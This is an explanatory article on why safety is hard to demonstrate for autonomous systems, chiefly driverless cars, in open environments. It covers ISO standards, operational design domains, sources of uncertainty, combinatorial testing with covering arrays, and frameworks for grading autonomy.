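# Environmental uncertainty, controllability and the limits of testing autonomous systems before deployment

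## What an open environment is and why it makes safety hard to show

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and *software agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using computer tools and networks, are a newer one. Autonomy comes in degrees. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) place advisory systems, which recommend an action for a person to carry out, at the lower end and systems that both decide and act at the upper end.

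Before such a system goes to work among people, someone has to show that it is safe enough for that use. They usually do this with an *assurance argument*, also known as a safety case, which is a structured argument with claims, evidence and stated assumptions. Engineers say "safe enough" because they do not promise zero harm. Car-industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, based on the probability and severity of harm and on what society's moral views deem unreasonable.

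How hard it is to show that a system is safe depends a good deal on where it will work. An *open environment* is one that changes over time and whose possible conditions nobody can fully list in advance. City streets are an open environment, unlike a welding station.

### A factory robot and a driverless car

A robot that welds car bodies works in a space built around it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for that space in *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, which covers perimeter guarding, restricted spaces, interlocks on starting and restarting, and an emergency stop. The companion standard for the robot itself, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not apply to service robots or household products to which the public can have access. The space does not need a physical fence, since safety scanners and light curtains can do the same job, according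 to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). The builders of the cell decide what the robot will normally meet and plan for a person walking in.

A driverless car operates on open roads rather than in an enclosed cell. In 2017 Volvo began testing automated driving in Australia with software trained to recognise deer and elk and predict their paths. The software failed with kangaroos, which account for 90% of collisions between animals and vehicles there. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car supplier Bosch, describes this case in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*. He also gives more ordinary examples: road signs go missing or change design, the same object looks different in different weather, and braking distance varies with speed, weather and road surface. Each of these is an *environmental parameter*, a feature of the surroundings that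 can vary and that affects safety. Other people's behaviour is also an environmental parameter, and a difficult one, because other drivers react to what the car does.

The makers of a driverless car use a written *operational design domain* (ODD) in place of a fence. It states the conditions under which the system is designed to operate, such as certain stretches of highway in fair weather with no overtaking, or a mapped district of a city. The ODD shrinks the problem, but the street remains an open environment, because drawing a boundary around a district does not identify everything that can happen inside it. The next section explains how to write an ODD precisely.

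### What conventional safety engineering takes for granted

Safety engineering for ordinary machines follows a settled order. Engineers look for hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and rate the risk of each. They write requirements to keep those risks acceptable, first for the whole machine and then for its parts. They then build the machine and verify by test and analysis that it meets the requirements. For the electronics in cars, the governing standard is ISO 26262, which requires a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, safety goals based on that analysis, measures against hardware failures and design faults, and a safety case at the end.

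This procedure works well, and it rests on conditions that are easy to overlook because ordinary machines meet them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list four:

- a responsible human operator can take over if the machine fails;
- the machine behaves deterministically, so that a test result today holds tomorrow;
- its operating context is well defined;
- the specification is correct and complete before operation begins.

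The last condition is the main reason safety is hard to show. Verification compares a system's behaviour with written requirements. If the specification writers did not foresee a situation, no requirement covers it, and the system can pass every test in the plan and still do harm on the road.

ISO acknowledged the difficulty when it published a second standard for cars, ISO 21448. In its introduction, ISO (2022) notes that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a vehicle depart from that functionality. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior by a vehicle with no broken parts. In one of its examples, automatic emergency braking software mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard for no reason.

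ISO attributes such an event to a hidden weakness in the system and a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Here the weakness is the car's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles, and the triggering condition is whatever it was about that sign in that place. Such a weakness can lie in the specification, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do about an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short for the speed. ISO calls the first an "insufficiency of specification" and the second a "performance insufficiency", and the two need different repairs.

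### From a complicated street to a doubtful argument

Burton and his co-authors have given the fullest account of how an open environment undermines the procedure. They start from the *semantic gap*, the gap between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they manage to specify. It arises because people's intentions are partly implicit and ambiguous, while a specification has to be explicit. Burton, Habli and colleagues concede that some gap exists in any large engineering project, and that field tests and reviews of requirements ordinarily keep it small, but they give three causes that widen it for autonomous systems.

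Safety is hard to show in an open environment for three reasons. First, the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. Second, the system itself is complex, because it needs several kinds of sensor as well as software that interprets scenes and predicts people's intentions. Third, the machine takes over decisions that people used to make. A human driver who meets a police officer waving traffic the wrong way up a one-way street does not need a rule for it. If there is no driver, somebody must already have specified what the car should do, including in situations where no option is fully safe.

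Burton, Habli and colleagues think machine learning mostly moves this problem elsewhere. In their illustration, a model rates part of a video frame as 83% likely to show a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Because the model learns from examples instead of rules, the engineers no longer have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they now have to show that what the model learned matches what they meant.

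*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) traces uncertainty in the safety case back to the environment, which is too complex to model completely. The car measures it through sensors with limited resolution, a limited field of view and noise. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in cameras and manhole covers that return spurious radar echoes. Software then interprets these flawed measurements with imperfect models. These limitations cause gaps in specification and gaps in performance, the two kinds that ISO names. Because nobody knows the full extent of those gaps, the people making the safety case face *assurance uncertainty*, doubt about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid.

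The last link is the least obvious, and a little notation helps. Let *i* be an input to the learned model *M*, such as a camera frame. Let *A(i)* stand for the designers' assumptions about inputs, for instance that the car is inside its ODD. Let *G(i, M(i))* be the guarantee they want from the output, for instance that the model locates an object to within 20 centimetres. The ideal would be:

for every input *i*, if *A(i)* holds, then *G(i, M(i))* holds.

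No realistic model achieves that, so Burton and Herd settle for a probability:

P( *G(i, M(i))* given *A(i)* ) ≥ AC,

where AC is the success rate that society or the regulator will accept, and where each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up in the ODD. That proportion is what nobody knows exactly for an open environment. Testers can only take a sample of inputs, count the failures and divide, treating every sampled input as equally likely.

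Suppose a detector fails on one clear frame in 10,000 and on one foggy frame in 100. A test set with 1% fog gives a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000. In a city where 10% of frames are foggy, the same detector fails about 11 times in 10,000, more than five times as often. A larger test set with the same share of fog would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be wrong for that city. The assumptions *A* can also become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets or people change how they behave around driverless cars.

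The example mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which later sections keep apart. *Chance variation* is randomness that remains however much is known, such as whether a particular child runs into the road this afternoon. *Lack of knowledge* is ignorance that more evidence could reduce, such as how often fog occurs in that city or whether kangaroos are a problem at all. Burton and Herd use a finer scale, taken from Dow, with four levels. The lowest is randomness in the world, which a variance describes. The second is statistical confidence in an estimate, the third is whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is whether the analysts understand the structure of the situation at all. Statistics work well on the lower two levels. Higher up, analysts increasingly have to rely on judgement, and Burton and Herd find that the gap between estimated and actual failure rates is most sensitive to these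 upper levels.

Using Burton and Herd's scheme, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that people too often blame machine learning for difficulties that come from open environments. Even if a car ran entirely on hand-written rules, someone would still need to work out which situations it might meet. Some problems do belong to learned models, such as large changes in output after tiny changes in input, or doubts about the labels in training data. But they hold that the uncertainty of an open world would remain after engineers had solved those problems, and that it can be reduced but never entirely removed. They therefore call for monitoring in the field after release and, if necessary, grounding the fleet.

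This account deserves some caution because it is a conceptual framework, and nobody has measured how much each link contributes. Rueß and Burton describe many of their claims as in need of "further substantiation or disproval". Burton also co-wrote most of the works that set out the framework, so they represent one line of thought rather than several independent findings. The framework is useful because reviewers can use it to decide where to look for problems. A safety case can fail because of the street, the sensors, the software or the sampling, and a good result on one of these does not make up for ignorance about another.

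### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 applies the same idea by sorting the scenarios inside an ODD into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). A scenario is roughly a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that connect them.

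| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Area 3 contains *unknown hazardous scenarios*, situations in which the system would behave dangerously and which nobody has yet identified. A kangaroo ahead of the car was plausibly such a scenario for Volvo's system until the Australian tests. Once the engineers had seen the problem, it moved to Area 2, where they could work on it, and a successful repair would move it to Area 1. The table therefore describes the developers' knowledge as much as the road, so a scenario can move between areas while conditions on the road stay the same.

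According to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers evaluate known hazardous scenarios mainly by verification, checking sensors, planning software and the whole vehicle against the listed cases. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running test fleets over long periods. It also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criterion they set earlier. Developers must therefore put a figure on the danger from situations that by definition nobody has described, and three of the sections below deal with how people try to do this.

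### Two meanings of control

The word "control" causes confusion in this field because people use it for two unrelated abilities.

*Controllability* is the ability of the people involved (drivers, passengers, pedestrians and remote operators) to prevent harm in time once a dangerous situation has begun. ISO treats a failure to gain control of a hazardous event as a contributor to the harm, not its source. If a driver-assistance system steers wrongly while the driver is asleep, the steering is the source, and the sleeping driver makes injury more likely. Under ISO 21448, engineers can set a hazardous behaviour aside if people can generally control every hazard it causes, or if the hazard causes no harm. Betschinske and colleagues note that unneeded emergency braking cannot be set aside, because it can lead to a rear-end collision, which is neither generally controllable nor harmless.

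*Test control* is a tester's ability to set the conditions of a test exactly and repeat them.

Either kind of control can exist without the other. In a simulator, a tester has nearly perfect test control and can put the same pedestrian at the same kerb a thousand times, but the situation under study may include no person able to stop the car. On a public road, an alert safety driver can brake, but nobody can reproduce the same traffic. Engineers also simplify the world to make tests repeatable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems (2026)* observes that such simplifications make testing tractable but leave doubt about how well the evidence carries over to real use.

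### Three claims to examine

A recurring argument in the literature is that harder tasks increase uncertainty about the environment and reduce controllability, so testing before deployment has limits.

The standard illustration of the claim about uncertainty is the move from highway to city driving. Burton, Habli and colleagues judge city vehicles far harder to assure, even though they may travel much more slowly, because city streets have more kinds of road users behaving in more varied ways. This judgement is plausible, but "harder" can mean a wider ODD, a longer task or one with less room for error, and these need not add uncertainty in the same way or by the same amount.

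The claim about controllability fits the industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the driver watches the road and takes over when needed. At Level 3, the system watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system deals with its own failures inside its ODD, and no one needs to be ready to take over. However, controllability depends on time as well as difficulty. Emergency braking is a narrow task, but Rueß and Burton point out that it has to work without human help because no person reacts fast enough.

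If a system can meet more situations, tests cover a smaller share of them, and if nobody can step in, nobody can correct on the road a failure that the tests missed. For both reasons, safety depends more on evidence gathered before deployment than it did for a machine with an operator beside it. It is a separate question whether the limit on testing comes from cost, which better methods could reduce, or would remain after any amount of testing. The answer may differ between estimating how often known events occur and finding out whether unknown ones exist.

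Engineers supplement testing with *runtime monitors*, which check during operation whether the system is still within its limits, and *fallbacks*, the actions it takes when it can no longer continue safely, such as stopping or handing over to a person. They can also use *staged release*, which begins with narrow conditions and widens them as evidence accumulates, as when a robotaxi service adds freeways only after building a record on city streets. These methods leave part of the work of showing safety until after deployment. They also require evidence that the monitor detects when the system leaves its limits, that the fallback is safe in the place where it is used, and that the early stages resemble the later ones closely enough to be informative.

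## Describing the environment and counting its combinations

An ODD often starts as a phrase such as "city streets in good weather". Before testing, engineers have to turn the phrase into conditions that a tester can reproduce and the vehicle can check as it drives. They choose the attributes that matter, give each one a range, state the exclusions, and decide how the vehicle will detect that it has left the domain.

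### Writing the domain down

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), lists attributes in three groups. *Scenery elements* are fixed things such as roads, junctions, signs and bridges. *Environmental conditions* include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are things that move, namely other road users and the vehicle itself.

Other machines need different lists of environmental conditions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes case studies of an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and a drone that inspects mines. Both operate without GPS. The underwater vehicle also has to cope with ocean currents, and the drone can lose its signal underground.

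Each attribute then needs a range and, where possible, a unit. "Light rain" means different things to different people, so ISO's example puts the limit at 2.5 mm an hour. The table below sketches an ODD for an imaginary robotaxi. The rain limit and the two speeds come from ISO's examples, and the rest is made up.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Excluded | How the car could check |
|---|---|---|---|
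| Place | Mapped streets in one district | Streets shared with pedestrians, mobile work zones | Position on the map, cameras for cones |
| Rain | Under 2.5 mm/h | Anything heavier | Rain sensor, weather service |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Anything faster | Wheel speed |
| Road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Trams, horse riders | Cameras, laser scanners |
| Conduct of others | People obeying signals and priority rules | Police directing traffic by hand | Cameras, not very reliably |

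The exclusions matter because of two default rules in ISO 34503. If the writer names a broad attribute, the ODD includes everything beneath it, so "rain" includes a cloudburst. If the writer names a zone, the ODD includes everything inside the zone unless the writer excludes it.

The last row is the hardest to write. ISO separates the ODD, which covers operating conditions, from the scenario, which covers what other people do and when. An ODD can include pedestrians on the street, but most of what they might do belongs in the test scenarios, so someone reviewing a safety case needs to read both.

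ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the conditions in the place where people want to use the vehicle, and the *current operational domain*, which is the conditions around the vehicle right now. The vehicle or a dispatcher compares current conditions with the ODD and needs to foresee an exit from the ODD early enough to act. The vehicle can then use a fallback or continue in a reduced mode; the section on operation explains how well this works. An ODD boundary can also include time, such as a tolerance of up to two minutes of heavy rain.

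The target domain usually contains things that the ODD leaves out. ISO says that in practice an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary between the two domains and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

### What the standards provide

ISO 34503 gives manufacturers, regulators and cities a common vocabulary and a set of rules for writing definitions. It requires an objective measurement for every attribute and lets users add their own attributes. It does not cover how to test an attribute or how a vehicle should monitor one.

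OpenODD, a standard from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), makes these definitions readable by software. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. The standard consists of a data model with rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can store an ODD as a spreadsheet, as a structured text file or in ASAM's own language for test scenarios, and software can translate between these formats. An earlier ASAM concept paper required the format to be measurable and verifiable and to set the boundaries of what to test. With such a file, a program can sort thousands of simulated scenarios into those inside the ODD, outside it and on the border.

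SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* lists defined variables for use in conversations with the public. It is intended for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, not privately owned cars.

Shakeri (2024) criticises earlier definitions of an ODD for relying on ambiguous terms and gives a more mathematical version in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Shakeri starts with a set of attributes A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each with its permitted values, and defines an operational domain as a set of *tuples*, lists that hold one value for each attribute. If the road can be a motorway or a local street and the weather can be dry or wet, there are four possible tuples. This definition makes it possible to count the combinations.

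### What a list of attributes leaves out

None of these formats describes how an attribute affects behaviour. ISO 34503 gives all top-level attributes equal importance. It requires writers to record how attributes depend on each other, but someone has to work out those dependencies first.

Friction shows why this matters. If a car brakes as hard as the road allows, its braking distance is roughly

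d = v² / (2μg),

where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose *μ* is 0.7 on a dry road. At 70 km/h the car needs about 28 metres, not counting the time it takes to react. If rain lowers *μ* to 0.4, the distance at the same speed grows to 48 metres, and slowing to 40 km/h reduces it to 16. The speed rule in the robotaxi's ODD is therefore a sensible one for rain.

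Suppose the rain stopped hours ago and the street has frozen, so that *μ* is 0.1. The rule allows 70 km/h because no rain is falling, and at that speed the car needs 193 metres to stop. The ODD has no row for ice or temperature. A reader who has only the list may miss this omission, but one who knows that rain is listed because it lowers friction will notice it quickly, since other things lower friction too.

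To keep its categories few, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) similarly assumes that a vehicle able to drive on a type of road can handle the markings, edges, signs and surfaces that usually occur there. This is reasonable for comparing products, which is the taxonomy's purpose, but a safety case would need evidence of what usually occurs on that type of road.

### Three richer descriptions

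Researchers have tried to record more of the structure of the environment in three main ways.

*SOCA* (Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020), a method for analysing the domain of an automated vehicle, simplifies the street into a *zone graph*. The graph drops the exact road geometry and keeps zones, each representing a distinct part of the road or a distinct interaction. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that one graph can describe many similar layouts.

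Engineers can combine the graph with a *Zwicky box*, a table that lists the options for each feature of a situation. For example, a pedestrian crossing may be empty or hold a pedestrian or a cyclist, the lane beyond it may be free or blocked, and the traffic light may be green, red or out of order. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 situations. The engineers strike out any that cannot occur and write down the required behaviour for the others, so a forgotten requirement shows up as an empty cell. However, the method misses situations that involve options the engineers did not list, such as a kangaroo on the crossing.

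The evidence for this approach is mostly that it has been adopted. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that ISO 34502, the standard for evaluating safety through scenarios, uses zone graphs. The paper also represents a nine-zone graph in a new diagram language and uses automated reasoning to enumerate collision cases. The ontology study demonstrates its related zone grid on two scenarios. These examples show that engineers can apply the technique, but they do not measure how many dangerous situations it finds that an ordinary review would miss.

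A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. Unlike a flat list, the network can show that snow makes both darkness and slippery roads more likely. If the arrows run from cause to effect, engineers can also use it to estimate what would happen if they changed a variable.

The error rate observed under a condition can differ from the rate that would result from imposing that condition. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a camera that overlooks 5.5% of objects on average. Its tables imply that the camera overlooks only about 4.8% of brightly lit objects, but most bright scenes are sunny, and the camera does better in sunshine for other reasons. If every object were bright and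 the weather stayed the same, the camera would overlook about 5.9%. In the example, adding a filter that favours bright images raises the overall rate to 5.66%, while a filter that favours medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

Gansch and colleagues also compare their network with a *fault tree*, the traditional diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of basic events and assumes those events are independent. Their example is an imaginary car with two sensors. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and makes the second less reliable. Removing dense traffic eliminates failures in the fault tree but only reduces them by a factor of about 3.6 in the network, because the network allows for imperfect links and for causes outside the model.

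They recommend that experts draw the arrows and that the probabilities come from data, since people are poor at estimating probabilities. The result therefore depends on the experts' picture of the world. The data in the example are invented, and Gansch and colleagues say the approach still needs validation with data from a real system. The percentages above therefore illustrate the reasoning but don't measure how much safer the approach makes a car.

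**Causal world models.** A "world model" is usually software that learns to predict what will happen next. In an article on safe autonomy, the University of York argues that safety-critical use also requires explicit assumptions, causal reasoning and operating boundaries. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that combines logical constraints, probabilities and causes. The model covers both the system's internal condition and its surroundings, and is meant to support hazard analysis, safety requirements and monitoring during operation.

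That would address the friction problem directly, because the model would connect ice to friction, friction to braking distance, and braking distance to a speed limit. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, 2022) similarly treats dangers as general classes with underlying causes that apply to many vehicles. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples. These show that an engineer can build such a model, but a fair test would have to check whether it leads a team to hazards that a careful team with a list had overlooked.

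SOCA seems the most practical option for now. Causal models are more useful when conditions influence one another, but they require more knowledge, and a wrong arrow in the model can mislead in the same way as a missing row in a table.

### Counting the combinations

Whichever description the engineers choose, it gives them parameters and values, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added parameter. If an ODD has 12 parameters and the engineers divide each into 5 values, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. Simulating them one after another, at one minute each, would take about 464 years.

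Testers rarely need to cover every combination of all 12 parameters. If a failure depends on only two conditions, such as a wet road and darkness, then any test on a wet road in the dark could reveal it, whatever the values of the other ten parameters. The 12 parameters form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650. They also form 220 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, for a total of 27,500.

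A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once, or every triple, or every larger group up to a chosen size. A small one shows how it saves work. Three parameters with two values each have eight full combinations, and four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Road | Light | Pedestrian present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
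| 3 | Wet | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Night | No |

For any two columns, the table includes all four combinations of their values, but no test has a pedestrian on a wet road at night. If the car fails only when all three conditions occur together, it passes every test.

A short calculation shows how large an array the 12-parameter ODD would need. Any two parameters have 25 combinations of values, and one test can include only one of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests. For an upper limit, note that a random test includes any given pair of values with probability 1/25. On average it covers 1/25 of the pairs still missing, so there must be some test that covers at least that share. A tester who always picks the best test available has at most

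1,650 × (24/25)ⁿ

pairs left after *n* tests. This falls below one at *n* = 182, and since the number of missing pairs is a whole number, none are left. The same argument for triples gives a minimum of 125 tests and a maximum of 1,273. Good software usually finds arrays well below the maximum.

| | 12 parameters | 15 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full combinations | 244,140,625 | 30,517,578,125 |
| Pairs of values | 1,650 | 2,625 |
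| Triples of values | 27,500 | 56,875 |
| Tests that suffice for all pairs | 182 | 193 |
| Tests that suffice for all triples | 1,273 | 1,364 |

Adding three parameters multiplies the number of full combinations by 125. It raises the number of pairs by about 60% and roughly doubles the number of triples, but only 11 more tests are enough to cover every pair. People who argue that testing is hopeless tend to cite the first row, and people who sell testing tools tend to cite the last two. Both sets of figures are correct, and which row matters depends on how many conditions must occur together for the system to fail.

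### How many conditions does a failure need?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. Between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the product, required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six.

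This is encouraging, but the limit of six may not carry over to driverless cars. The parameters of those products were mostly settings and inputs with clear values, whereas a learned vision system reacts to fine details of an image, and a row marked "night" covers a great many images. Even if the limit did carry over, an array that covers every group of six values in the 12-parameter example would need at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests, and the argument above guarantees that such an array exists only at about 258,000.

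The network of Gansch and colleagues shows how two conditions together can cause a problem that neither causes alone. In their invented data, the second sensor misses 0.8% of nearby objects in dense traffic and 0.24% of distant objects in light traffic, but 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic. Someone who tested distance and traffic separately would see little reason for concern.

The example also shows a weakness of covering arrays, which work best when a given combination always fails or always passes. Here, a single test with a distant object in dense traffic has only a 6.4% chance of showing a miss, so an array can include that pair and still pass every test. A tester would need 46 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

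An array that divides rainfall into five values also misses anything that happens between them. Like the test set with too little fog in the previous section, the array does not match how often conditions occur in real driving, so its pass rate does not estimate how often the car will fail in service.

### Recognising an incomplete description

All of these counts start from a list of parameters, and a covering array cannot reveal a parameter missing from that list. A reviewer cannot prove that a list is complete but can spot some signs of problems by reading it.

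Vague terms are the easiest problem to spot. Two people would draw the limits of "good visibility" or "normal traffic" in different places. Names for types of road also vary in meaning between regions, so ISO 34503 asks users to define each type they mention. But the standard itself uses the vague term "blurred" in its list of lane markings, and it leaves users to define the quality of signs. One check is to give two engineers the ODD and an hour of recorded driving, and ask each of them to mark when the car was inside the ODD. The wording needs work if they disagree, and an attribute is missing if they notice a condition that they cannot express in the ODD's terms.

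Other attributes have a clear definition but no usable sensor. Road friction is precisely defined in physics, but a car generally cannot measure it on a patch of road before reaching that patch. ISO requires a definition that lets the vehicle detect whether it is still inside its ODD. A friction limit of "*μ* above 0.4" fails that requirement unless the engineers replace it with something measurable, such as temperature and recent rain, and show how often the substitute is wrong.

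Conditions that other people control are harder to describe. A road authority can reverse the direction of a lane at rush hour or move a work zone overnight. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* describes robots from different manufacturers that have to complete a task together in an environment that no single developer fully controls.

The human operator can be one of those missing conditions. ISO 34503 keeps the role of the driver or dispatcher outside the ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a different approach for autonomous ships, an "operational envelope" developed by Rødseth and colleagues that includes the capabilities of the ship's operators as well as the fallbacks. The ODD of a remotely supervised car may satisfy the format and still omit the supervisor and the radio link, on which the car's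 safety depends.

Finally, the values in an ODD file go out of date. Fraunhofer warns that a model no longer matches real conditions if nobody updates it. A city may lower its speed limits, or snowbanks may narrow a lane for three months, while the file stays the same. A reviewer can ask when someone last checked each value against the actual streets and who is responsible for checking it again.

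## How uncertainty grows when the system takes on a harder task

Engineers describe an environment with a particular task in mind, so a harder task usually requires a longer description and involves many more combinations of conditions. A harder task can also make it less certain what the system will encounter, because the task takes longer, provokes reactions from other people, or runs for years in a place that keeps changing. But a more capable system can cope with more of what it encounters, which is a reason to expect uncertainty to fall as capability rises.

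### A definition of autonomy based on uncertainty

In *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, the control engineer Antsaklis (2019) defines a system as autonomous only relative to a set of goals, *G*, and a set of uncertainties, *U*. The system must reach every goal in *G* under every uncertainty in *U* without human help. The goal of a car's cruise control, for example, is a roughly constant speed, and its uncertainties include hills, gusts of wind, the road surface and a cold engine. If there were no uncertainties, engineers could program every action in advance.

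Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, compares an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on rails that passengers are very unlikely to cross, so most of its uncertainty comes from people getting on and off. Even if the car stays in one lane, it has to deal with traffic lights, pedestrians, drivers who change lanes without warning, and weather that affects its sensors and brakes. Both have much the same goal of carrying people from one place to another, but the car needs more autonomy because it faces more uncertainty (*U*).

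Antsaklis turns this into a formula:

L = M_G × M_U,

where *L* is the level of autonomy, *M_G* measures the goals the system can achieve, and *M_U* measures the uncertainties under which it can achieve them. For a given *L*, a larger *M_G* means a smaller *M_U*. Suppose that engineers have built a controller that keeps a machine stable and then add another that makes it follow a moving target. The machine can now do more, but it may tolerate less disturbance while following the target. The trade also works in the other direction. Rails, fixed lanes and an assumption of good weather all reduce uncertainty, and this leaves room for more goals.

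The formula is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measurement. Antsaklis wants *M_G* to reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and *M_U* the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties, but neither has an agreed unit. Antsaklis also concedes that comparing systems with different goals is more complex. A robot that does ten jobs in a closed warehouse could get the same *L* as a car that does one job on open streets, though nobody would assess their safety the same way.

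Under this definition, the more autonomous of two systems with the same goals is the one that copes with more uncertainty. Autonomy and uncertainty therefore trivially rise together, but people do not necessarily know less about the more autonomous system's surroundings. If an airport used software capable of city driving to run its train, the track would be as predictable as before.

Antsaklis measures what a system can cope with, but a safety case also depends on what its assessors don't know. In an open environment, the assessors cannot complete *U*, the list of uncertainties, so at best they can show that the system copes with the ones somebody thought of.

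### Two frameworks for grading a task

A task can be harder in many ways, and a single scale of autonomy hides the differences. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) grades a system on eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers wrote every rule | Engineers gave mostly high-level objectives |
| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changes | Copes with several unforeseen kinds of change and improves with experience |
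| Breadth | One type of task | Variants of many types of task |
| Depth | One routine step | Many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | No limit on the kinds of things present or on how they interact |
| Environmental dynamism | Almost no change during operation | At least two of the frequency, speed and size of changes are high |
| Independence from intervention | Cannot function unless a person keeps intervening | Nobody intervenes in any intended use |
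| Independence from oversight | A person watches all the time | People check the records only after an accident or incident |

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines along one corridor, and the hospital's managers want it to serve the whole building. It still does one type of task, so its breadth stays the same. Its depth increases because it now has to call lifts and plan routes, and its environment becomes more diverse because it meets visitors, beds and children. If its adaptiveness doesn't increase too, the managers should worry. INSYTE has no rule that combines the eight levels into a warning, so someone has to notice the mismatch.

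Porter and colleagues argue that single scales can make a system look safer than it is. For example, a car with only Level 2 automation may still operate in fast-changing surroundings that are hard for its driver to manage. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE in two rounds, mainly to judge whether it was usable and useful. That is a reasonable test of a classification, but it doesn't show that systems with higher levels fail more often. Burton and Habli are among the co-authors, so INSYTE is not fully independent of the earlier work on the semantic gap.

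INSYTE grades only the environment that the system can perceive. If its definitions are taken literally, a car that cannot detect ice gets no higher grade for diversity when the streets freeze, although that is when its assessors should be most concerned about safety. A reviewer who uses the two environmental dimensions should therefore also list the conditions that the sensors miss.

The older *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The group uses a washing machine to explain why there are three. The machine needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its mission and surroundings are simple.

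Mission complexity includes time limits, precision, coordination with others, opponents, and how much knowledge the task requires. Environmental complexity includes weather, light, terrain, radio interference and moving objects. Evaluators score individual measures and take their weighted average for each axis. They could then average the three axes, but the working group thinks a single number would probably oversimplify.

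NIST postulates that risk grows with the difference between the level a mission requires and the level the system possesses, on any of the framework's three axes. It expects lower risk when the system meets or exceeds the requirement, though some may remain. NIST gives no accident data for this and calls for further investigation. The comparison is still useful because it separates improvements in the system from increases in the mission's demands. Either can happen without the other, but people often confuse them when they say that uncertainty rises with capability.

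### Longer tasks and larger fleets

A longer task gives the system more chances to meet something unforeseen. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of bringing a condition that nobody planned for. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such condition is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each step of a task independently has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting unforeseen conditions, the chance of meeting them at least once is about 1% over 10 steps, passes 50% at 693 steps, and reaches about 63% over 1,000. To keep the chance at 1% over 1,000 steps, unforeseen conditions would have to be 100 times rarer, at about one in 100,000 steps.

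The assumption that steps are independent makes a large difference. Suppose the unforeseen conditions all come from weather that lasts a whole trip, so that one trip in 1,000 is affected from start to finish and the rest not at all. The chance per step is still 0.1%, but the chance per trip is also 0.1%, however many steps it has. Real tasks lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

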